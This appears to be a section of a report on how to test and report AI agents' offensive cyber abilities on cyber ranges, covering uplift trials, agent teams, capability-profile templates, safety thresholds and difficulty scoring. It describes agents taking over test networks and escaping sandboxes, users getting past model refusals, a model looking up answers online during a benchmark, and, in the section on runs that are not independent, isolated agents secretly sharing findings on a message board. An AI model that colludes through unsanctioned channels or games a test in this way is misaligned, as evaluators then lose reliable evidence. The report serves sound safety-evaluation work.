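The timing of help matters too. Suppose an agent gets stuck after step 10 of a range, receives one hint three hours later and finishes at step 22. If the evaluator logged the hint, readers can see that the agent completed 10 steps unaided and 22 with help, instead of seeing only the final 22. A hint during the run probably helps more than the same hint in the opening prompt, because the person giving it already knows where the agent is stuck.

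### RAND's trial and its retest with Claude Code

Uplift is the difference between how well people do with AI and how well similar people do without it. AISI commissioned RAND to measure uplift for attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

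The challenges formed three attack chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

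AI may still have made a difference. If half the participants were novices, only about 39 novices had AI and about 39 did not. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be about 22 points either way, so the 18-point result is consistent with anything from no uplift to a very large one. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that AI helped them start more than finish.

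The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on.

RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This time researchers, not novices, typed the prompts. They left out any meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

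RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without cyber expertise. This is plausible, since the prompts contained little, but the retest didn't show it. The researchers already knew the challenges and could recognise a hung process, whereas a novice might stop a process that was working or give up too early. RAND also moved from chatbots to an agent and from older models to newer ones between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. A second trial could test RAND's conclusion by giving novices Claude Code.

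RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, which gave at least one attempt a head start and saved time and money.

### Why an autonomous score is not a limit on what a person could do

AISI didn't measure uplift on Zero Energy. The autonomous score can't replace that measurement, because a person and a model may fail at different steps.

Suppose an agent can complete every step of a 32-step range except step 11, and a person can do step 11 but little else. The agent scores 10 steps alone and the person may score zero, but together they could take over the network. A little help at the right moment can therefore raise the score a great deal.

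A person who uses the model well should do at least as well as the agent alone, because they can always leave it to work. But many people won't use it well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people's ineffective prompts and gaps in subject knowledge often limited the results. An autonomous agent avoids some of these problems because it writes its own prompts and chooses its own tools. So the autonomous score may underestimate what an expert could achieve with the same model and overestimate what a beginner who keeps interrupting it could achieve.

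Evidence is mixed on whether experienced people or novices benefit more from AI. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams gained from AI and less skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). In RAND's trial, however, novices gained more. Neither result is strong. RAND's difference could be chance, and the competition teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so the less skilled teams that used it may already have been weaker than those that didn't. The tools also differed, and a beginner may find it easier to learn from a chatbot than to supervise an agent.

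### Early teams of agents

Several agents can work separately on the same target, divide the work by role, or share findings through a common channel. Claims that teams do better than single agents are often based on two older studies, which used models that are now far behind the best.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents built on GPT-4. A planner explored a website and chose what to investigate, a manager assigned the work, and six specialists tried different kinds of attack. The test used 14 real web vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

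The team succeeded in 18% of its attempts and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. These rates were 4.3 and 2.0 times those of a single GPT-4 agent, but the ratios are based on small counts. Assuming five attempts at each vulnerability, the rates fit 13 successes in 70 attempts for the team and 3 in 70 for the single agent, with the team exploiting six of the 14 vulnerabilities and the single agent three. A single agent that received a description of the vulnerability did better than the team, exploiting about 11 of the 14.

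One attempt by the team can also contain several smaller ones. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the manager called three specialists three times each, which makes nine smaller attempts. The average run cost $4.39. Zhu and colleagues compare this with $3.52 for the agent with the description, but that isn't the agent that the team beat.

Still, the team's setup affected its success rate. When Zhu and colleagues called the specialists at random, without the planner and manager, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 13, to below the single agent's. Removing the specialists' reference documents cut the rate by about half.

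Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, controlled spending better by giving all the agents in a team a combined limit of $3 per challenge. A planner delegated tasks to executors, each of which started with an empty history and returned a summary. Before that, an "auto-prompter" explored the challenge and wrote the planner's opening prompt. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 CTF challenges:

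| System | Challenges solved | Average cost of a solved challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 38 (19.0%) | $0.52 |
| Team without the auto-prompter | 44 (22.0%) | $0.74 |
| One executor, without the planner | 28 (14.0%) | $0.36 |
| EnIGMA, an earlier single agent | 27 (13.5%) | $0.35 |

The planner seems to have helped, while the auto-prompter did not help on this benchmark. But the single executor may have faced a tighter limit than the team. Each executor could take at most 100 turns. The planner could keep starting new executors, but an executor working alone might run out of turns before it ran out of money.

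The GPT-4o results are a reason to be cautious about small differences in scores. GPT-4o solved 21 challenges with the planner and 18 without it. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.95, which should hardly matter, also reduced the number to 18. Udeshi and colleagues take the second drop as evidence for the higher temperature, but it looks more like normal variation between runs.

The score also depends on which model fills each role. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executors, the team solved only 26 challenges. Listing this team as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multi-agent" would be misleading because it omits the executors' model.

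### Comparing one agent with a team on equal terms

A team of five agents with 20 million tokens each can use 100 million in total. If the team completes The Last Ones and a single agent with 20 million does not, the result is almost no evidence about the effect of teamwork, because no model AISI tested had completed that range with less than 30 million. The single agent might also have succeeded with 100 million. To measure the effect of teamwork, the evaluator has to give one agent the team's total token budget.

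David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, came closer to this with 600 runs on 20 small vulnerable programs. They tested five arrangements with three models, keeping the tools, the basic prompts and the maximum budget per run the same. An arrangement got full credit only if it identified the vulnerability and proved it on the running program. Multiplying the published cost per success by the success rate gives the average cost of a run:

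| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Three agents that work separately | 64.2% | 9.2 cents |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | 9.7 cents |
| A planner that directs a specialist | 36.7% | 4.2 cents |
| A hybrid with two branches | 51.7% | 8.0 cents |

The best arrangement cost about three times as much as one agent. Most runs finished long before any limit, so setting the same maximum did not make spending equal. The average run lasted two and a half minutes, while the timeout was half an hour.

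The winning agents also didn't collaborate. The system kept the best of their separate results, so their 13-point lead comes from having three tries. Running the single agent three times could give much the same benefit.

The voting team cost about the same as the three separate agents but did 18 points worse, so spending probably explains little of the gap. Voting itself may not be the cause, though, because this version tested at most two candidate vulnerabilities per run, while each separate agent worked through its own list. The planner's system tested only one. David and Gervais therefore measured the combined effect of coordination and fewer guesses.

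Having three tries helped most when the agents couldn't read the program's source code. The three separate agents beat the single agent by 20 points without the code (95% interval 8 to 33) and by about 7 points with it (0 to 15). Each program had fewer than 50 lines of code and one main vulnerability, so a team had little work to divide. The results may not carry over to a large network, where there is more work to divide.

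None of these cyber studies gave one agent and a team the same total number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. They tested five team designs with three families of models. The single agent matched or beat the teams, except when it could no longer make good use of its context. They attribute many of the gains teams showed in earlier work to extra compute and to how the models handled their context.

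That exception could matter on a cyber range, where an agent's history gets very long. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* suggests it matters less than it used to. Designers adopted multi-agent systems partly because a single model ran out of context space, and stronger models have eased that problem. In the paper's tests on CTF ranges, single-agent systems could outperform most multi-agent ones.

Giving a team and a single agent the same total number of tokens doesn't make the comparison completely fair. Suppose again that each command adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Without compaction, one agent can make 200 calls with 20 million tokens. Four agents with 5 million each can make about 100 calls apiece, or 400 in total, because each rereads a shorter history. The team can therefore run up to twice as many commands, depending on how many tokens it uses for messages. A single agent can get a similar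 saving by compacting its history, so the evaluator should compare the team with an agent that does this, and report the number of commands as well as the tokens.

An attacker in a hurry might care more about time than tokens. Agents working in parallel can finish sooner for the same number of tokens, and an evaluator who wants to measure this time saving should report elapsed time separately.

### When runs are not independent

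Agents may also collaborate without permission. In OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident, agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged information on a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

If this happens in a cyber range test, the evaluator can no longer treat the runs as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a way through a network alone. Twelve isolated runs would produce about one success on average. Now suppose that the twelve agents share a message board, and that any agent can follow a route once another has posted it. All twelve will succeed if at least one finds the route, and the chance of that is

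1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

A perfect score of 12 out of 12 would then be the most likely result for a model that usually fails alone. The usual 95% interval for that score, 74% to 100%, would lie well above the model's success rate when it works alone.

The result can still be useful, because an attacker might deliberately run twelve agents with a message board. But the twelve agents together count as one attempt by a team. To estimate the team's success rate, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole exercise with twelve new agents and a clean network.

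Agents can affect one another without a message board. The head start that RAND observed came from the state of the target. In a live CTF competition, the scoreboard can have a similar effect on agents that share an account. According to *CTFusion*, once one agent solves a challenge, the others see it as solved and can't attempt it from scratch. Giving every agent its own account would fill the public rankings with extra teams. *CTFusion* therefore puts a program between the agents and the competition that keeps a separate record for each agent and sends only the first correct answer to the live server, so the agents appear as one team.

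The profile should state whether a shared channel between agents was possible and how the evaluator checked for one. Separate copies of the range do not rule out a channel if the runs share storage, an account or a server that all the agents can write to. The evaluator can put a different made-up machine name in each copy and search the other runs' transcripts for it, and can also compare the times of the successes. If one agent finds a route after ten hours and five others use the same route within the next hour, the evaluator should look for a channel before reporting six successes. Running each agent alone gives a cleaner result but takes longer.

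### What to record

| Setting | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | How many started, and how many worked at the same time |
| Roles | Each agent's job, model, tools and prompt |
| Channel | How agents could exchange information, whether the evaluator intended it, and any checks for other channels |
| Shared memory | Notes, files and accounts that more than one agent could use |
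| Total budget | Tokens, commands, money and time for the whole team, and how the agents divided them |
| Human actions | What the person did or typed, why, when, and how much they knew about security and the range |

The log of human actions should use the same units as the budget. An entry might read "Run 4, 2 hours 10 minutes, 31 million tokens: operator stopped a frozen scan and told the agent to continue." A reader can then find that point on the capability curve and see how far the agent had got before anyone intervened. If nobody intervened, the profile should record that, because an empty log could also mean that nobody kept one.

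## Writing and reading a capability profile

The template below splits the seven entries of a capability profile into 11 rows, because an evaluator may know one part of an entry but not the rest. Every row needs an answer, even if the answer is "none", "default" or "unknown".

| Entry | What to record | Unit or form | Likely misreading if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint, release status, end of training data, reasoning setting | Identifier, dates, tokens per call | One checkpoint's result counts for every model with the same name |
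| Safeguards | Status of each layer | On, off or observing | A refusal looks like a lack of skill, or anyone seems able to get the same result |
| Host | Software, processor, memory, internet access | Versions, cores, gigabytes, reachable addresses | A crash or a missing program looks like the model's limit |
| Starting position | Place in the network, credentials | Network section, list of accounts | A takeover from inside looks like a break-in from outside |
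| Range | Patch date, defences, defenders, planted weaknesses | Date, list of defences on and off | Beating an unwatched network looks like beating a company |
| Tools and scaffold | Tools, loop, full prompt, work spent on tuning | Version numbers, text, hours of work | The toolkit's skill looks like the model's |
| Memory | Context window, compaction, note files, resets | Tokens, method | A lost detail looks like poor planning |
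| Budget | Every cap, and which one ended each run | Tokens, turns, hours, dollars | Running out of tokens looks like inability |
| Attempts | Runs started, finished and left out | Counts | The best of ten runs looks typical |
| Feedback and scoring | Messages about progress, submissions allowed, rule for cheating | Text, count | A lucky guess looks like knowledge |
| Collaboration | Human actions, other agents | Timed log, count | A team's result looks like one agent's |

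The evaluator should fill in the template from the configuration before the first run and again from the logs afterwards. If an answer has changed, as the starting position on Zero Energy would have, both versions are worth publishing.

Leaving a row out of the profile can also make one model look better than another. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes a check of transcripts from Cybench, where the agents had internet access. GPT-5 solved a task by finding the flag or a walk-through online three times, o3 did so once, and none of the nine other models did. If the profile didn't record internet access, a reader would credit GPT-5 with hacking skill for answers it had looked up.

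### Two published tests side by side

The next table fills in the template for AISI's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, published in December. AISI's April post omits several settings that McFadyen and colleagues give for the original study on the same range. The table includes these settings but labels them "original study", because AISI may have changed them for Mythos Preview. The December column draws on AISI's announcement and press accounts of its technical report, so the report itself may give some of the settings marked "not stated".

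| Entry | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Early checkpoint; reasoning setting not stated | Pre-release version; reasoning setting not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Off; which layers not stated |
| Host | Not stated (original study: Kali Linux tools) | Kali Linux, internet off; processor and memory not stated |
| Starting position | Network access, no login | Network access, no login, unintended route to internal services |
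| Range | Planted route, no defensive software, no defenders; patch date not stated | No planted route, endpoint protection, nobody responding to alerts, patches from before September 2026, Credential Guard off |
| Tools and scaffold | Not stated (original study: ReAct agent, extra security tools) | Prompt gave only the objective; scaffold not stated |
| Memory | Not stated (original study: compaction) | Not stated |
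| Budget | 100 million tokens; other caps not stated | No cap stated; median use 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours, $168 |
| Attempts | 10 | 12, all finished |
| Feedback and scoring | Steps completed out of 32; feedback not stated | Recovery of an administrator's password hash; feedback not stated |
| Collaboration | Autonomous; no log of human actions | Autonomous; no log of human actions |

The "pre-release version" comes from OpenAI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

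AISI gave a token cap in April but not the status of the safeguards, while the December accounts give the status of the safeguards but no token cap. The April post also gives sample sizes, though only in the caption to its chart. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs each at up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5 had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five that went further, so its curve is less certain beyond 10 million tokens.

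The comparison supports these claims:

- Each model can take over a small imitation network on its own if it starts with network access and nobody tries to stop it.
- GPT-6.2 Astra did this against stronger controls than Mythos Preview faced, and without a planted route.
- AI agents probably improved between April and November. The better evidence for this is GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, because Sol and the Astra models attacked the same network.

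It doesn't support these:

- That GPT-6.2 Astra is about three times as capable because it won 100% of its runs and Mythos Preview won 30%. The networks and the definitions of success were different.
- That the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes. This may well be true, but none of the published results include an attempt by Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. The Last Ones has a planted route, so it gave Mythos Preview no chance to show whether it could manage without one.
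- That GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper to use. AISI gave no cost for the April runs.
- That either model could have got into its network from the internet.
- That either model could avoid a capable security team. Haigh made this point about Zero Energy, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, or GPT-6.2 Astra on The Last Ones, would settle much more than another reading of the two reports.

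Which gaps in a profile matter depends on whether the agent succeeded. After a success, a reader should look for anything that made the job easier, such as a good starting position, hints, a powerful toolkit or the absence of defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's unknown token cap does little to weaken its 12 successes. After a failure, a reader should check what could have held the agent back: safeguards, memory, budget and the host's hardware. The unknown cap matters a great deal for Sol, which may have run out of tokens. Missing information matters just as much for Mythos Preview's seven incomplete runs, some of which might have ended in refusals.

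A side-by-side table also helps readers catch simple mix-ups. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", nearly the same words AISI had used for The Last Ones. The article does later mention stronger controls.

### Existing guidance

Evaluators would have to combine several existing documents to write a complete capability profile for a cyber range. One of these is the US government's NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An international guide still linked to this draft in July, and no final version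 seems to have appeared since.

Some comments on the draft are relevant to cyber ranges. *NIST benchmark reliability* argues that accuracy isn't enough and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate objective. On a range, that would mean measuring how consistently an agent can take over the network, as well as whether it can. NIST reports that CAISI has separately suggested that evaluators standardise what agents may do on each benchmark. This would make scores more comparable and cheating easier to spot.

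The guide from July is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. According to the guide, evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find out what it can do at its best. If they change the protocol along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which is more than most published range tests report.

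But the guide excludes agent tests and human uplift studies, which are most of what evaluators use cyber ranges for. The Network says many of the guide's practices also suit agents, and refers readers to the NIST draft and other work for scaffold design and sandbox configuration. It also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Evaluators would struggle to meet that requirement without recording the settings.

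The most detailed checklist comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), whose *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria. Some criteria are alternatives, so that an evaluator who uses human graders, for example, answers different questions from one who uses a model to grade. The criteria include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results.

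STREAM also covers matters outside a capability profile. An evaluator should state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. For Zero Energy, AISI could have stated before the test what it would conclude from one success in 12 runs.

STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology, and a cyber version doesn't seem to have appeared. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it would be relatively straightforward, which is probably right for the model, the grading and the number of runs. But the checklist has no separate lines for the agent's starting position, its network access, the defences it faces or help during a run, since a benchmark of biology questions doesn't need them. A cyber version would have to add all four, which are among the settings that caused the most trouble on Zero Energy.

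The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published the technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* in February 2026. The report, based on discussions among member companies, recommends that companies state the assumptions in their threat models, which describe who might attack and how. These assumptions include the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the attacker's level of ability, and which weaknesses are in scope. The report also suggests matching each threat model to particular tests.

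A capability profile lets a company match a test to the attackers it is worried about. A company worried about a novice with a rented server learns little from a test in which the agent had an expert's toolkit and a month of tuning. The same test may still understate the threat from a government's hackers.

### Safety thresholds

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their wording usually contains assumptions about the test, stated or not. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity level in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from end to end against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

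| Wording | Settings a test would need |
|---|---|
| "zero-day exploits" | Up-to-date software; a record of training data and internet access, to rule out flaws that the agent had read about |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Several real products, with their usual protections on |
| "without human intervention" | No hints; a log showing that nobody steered the agent |
| "end-to-end" | A start outside the network and a finish at the attacker's final aim |
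| "novel strategies" | No planted route, and no toolkit that already contains the plan |
| "hardened targets" | A list of defences, including any defenders |
| "only a high level desired goal" | A prompt that names the objective and no subtasks |

The Last Ones is barely relevant to either condition, because its network was weakly defended and its designers planted the route. Zero Energy comes much closer to the second condition. Its result is good evidence for "novel strategies", because the agents received only an objective and had to find their own way. But the evidence for "end-to-end" is weak, because the router fault let the agents skip the outer machines and the goal was only to obtain a password hash. It is also debatable whether the network counts as hardened, since it had strong controls but no Credential Guard and nobody to respond to alerts.

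OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI based this partly on expert-led assessments in which Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

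This evidence is directly relevant to the first condition, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the experts did. They may only have chosen the targets and checked the results, or they may have suggested where to look. OpenAI summarizes its finding more plainly by saying that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than no human intervention at all. The same sentence includes the qualification "with the right tools and access", and a profile would state which tools and what access.

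The term "hardened" is also unclear. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of real software and devices, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges. In one, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

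OpenAI and Irregular could both be right. They may have used different targets, budgets or amounts of expert help, and they may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies agree little on what counts as good security practice. A list of the protections that were switched on would be more useful than the word "hardened".

Other companies' thresholds, which the Forum lists, apply to different settings. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, for example one that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. Zero Energy couldn't show that a model had crossed this threshold, because its network was small and its patches were at least ten weeks old. Amazon's threshold involves substantial help to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of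 hacking, so a test of it would need participants with about that level of skill.

OpenAI's Critical conditions also leave out the budget and the success rate. A model that finds a way into a hardened system once in a hundred attempts, at a cost of $1 million, "can" do it in some sense. Few criminals could afford to use it, though a government could. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its decision should publish the budget and number of attempts it had in mind.

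### Scoring the difficulty of a scenario with SOLVE+

Even with a full account of the agent's settings, a reader can't tell how hard the attack was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for rating the difficulty of attacks, which is still at version 0.5 and open to comments. It extends SOLVE, which leading AI companies have used to rate individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

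Scenario designers score each scenario once, before they test any model on it. They divide it into steps and rate each step's difficulty in five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people) and operational security (staying hidden). Each rating is a weighted average of several narrower ones, and tables describe what the numbers mean. For the breadth of reconnaissance, a 0 means that the solver receives the exact address and service to attack, and a 10 means that the target is hardened and actively resists being surveyed.

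If the five ratings for a step are c₁ to c₅, the score for that step is

s = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^c₅ − 4).

The subtraction keeps capabilities rated zero from adding to the score. The exponentials make the score depend mostly on the hardest capability. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7.

The authors then combine the m steps and add a sixth capability, planning and orchestration, which they rate once for the whole scenario:

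SOLVE+ = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₘ − (m − 1)),

where P is the planning score. Planning can therefore add at most two points.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step imitation of espionage by APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, the planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84, and the other nine steps together add about 1.2, for a total of 5.4. Every step is rated "Easy" (below 4.0), suitable for a newcomer to security research, but the whole scenario is rated "Medium" and requires an experienced researcher. This fits Irregular's earlier finding that models may do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in sequence.

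The total depends partly on how the scenario is divided into steps. Two steps that each score 3.0 contribute about as much as one step that scores 3.7, so a finer division can raise the total for the same attack. It helps that Irregular has a second person review the scores before it uses a new scenario, and that it publishes each step's score alongside the total.

SOLVE+ rates the scenario, so its score stays the same whether the agent has a bare shell or Incalmo's high-level actions. But a few settings in the capability profile also change the scenario. If the evaluator adds a map to the prompt, the rating for reconnaissance should fall. If nobody is watching the network, as on The Last Ones, the rating for operational security should be close to zero. The evaluator should therefore state which version of the range and prompt the score applies to.

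SOLVE+ is harder to apply to a range like Zero Energy, because nobody can divide a route into steps until someone has found it. Evaluators could score the route afterwards, but it might be easier than the one the next agent takes. This is a serious limitation if they move towards ranges without planted routes.

The bands also describe difficulty for people, and different things may be hard for models. On FrontierCyber, which Irregular grouped by predicted difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top group, so the predictions had some value. Irregular may not have used SOLVE+ to make them, so these results are a reason for caution about human difficulty scales in general, not a test of SOLVE+.

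### Disclosure

The most serious objection to publishing full profiles is that they could help attackers. A prompt and scaffold that took a team months to tune might save a criminal the same work. A detailed description of the range could also make later scores less reliable, because later models might be trained on it.

Most of the template carries little of this risk. Knowing that a run had 100 million tokens, or that the evaluator repeated it ten times, doesn't help anyone attack a network. The sensitive material is mainly the tuned prompts, any custom tools, the solution to the range and the details of unpatched flaws. Evaluators already leave out some of this. Irregular, for example, gave only a general description of the flaws Astra found, because some may still be present in systems in use.

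Staged disclosure is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator publishes the harmless rows at once and gives the full profile to an independent organisation. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details, and also recommend that the organisation contribute a statement to the published report. The evaluator could release the rest once the flaws are patched and the range is no longer in use.

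The outside organisation has to be independent of the test, though. AISI could vouch for the settings of a company's test, but another organisation would have to check the settings of AISI's own tests. Sharing details privately also loses some of the benefit of publishing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as government institutes, but argues that public reporting would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. For example, an expert in Windows networks who has no contract with AISI might notice that a missing defence matters.

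### Cost

Testing every combination of settings would be prohibitively expensive. If each of the template's 11 rows had only two possible values, there would be 2,048 combinations. Running each one ten times, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, would come to about $3.4 million for one model on one range.

But recording a setting takes very little work, and most of the values are already in configuration files and logs. The evaluator can then choose which settings to vary. Changing one row at a time requires only 12 combinations, which would cost about $20,000 at the same price. This misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a larger budget that helps only when the agent has compaction, so a few likely pairs are worth testing too. If even that is too much, the evaluator should vary the setting most likely to change the conclusion, which after a failure will often be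 the budget.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to reduce the cost of testing at several budgets. The evaluator would check whether the hardest tasks a model can complete are still getting harder as the budget grows. Once they stop getting harder, the evaluator would have some reason to stop raising the budget. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but whether this is possible is still on its list of open questions.

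A flat curve can be misleading on a range. No model AISI tested had completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete takeovers and tried budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would record zero each time, and might stop just before reaching a budget large enough for a model to succeed. Giving partial credit reduces this risk. A minimum budget also applies only to a particular model and range, so one that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

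The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science hasn't settled whether tests run on a capped budget are good practice. They seem acceptable for tracking a trend if the evaluator states the cap, but they are much less acceptable as evidence that a model is safe.

A short summary needs a smaller set of entries than the full template. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform certification, regulation and insurance, so many of the people who use them have no technical background. They may read only a sentence or two. Seven facts seem essential: the checkpoint, the safeguards, the starting position, the defenders, the token cap, the number of runs and any human help. For the April test, they fit into two sentences:

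> An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a cyber range with no defenders, in 3 of 10 unaided runs of up to 100 million tokens. It started on the network without a login. AISI did not state whether the model's safeguards were on.

This is longer than "Mythos Preview can take over a company network", but it is much harder to misunderstand.

### Ageing

Profiles also go out of date as prices fall, companies replace models, and open-weight models catch up. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards so that they interrupt legitimate work less often, so a test of the public product could give a different score a few months later even if the model hasn't changed.

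Because a profile can go out of date, it makes sense to include dates, but the profile is still worth writing. A record of what happened in April remains true, even if it may no longer describe the present. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a higher score the following year comes from a better model, a larger budget or an easier starting position.

Evaluators can also keep a profile useful for longer by saving a copy of the range and scaffold and running an older model alongside each new one, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This works only while the older model is available, so an open-weight model is a safer long-term reference than a closed one.
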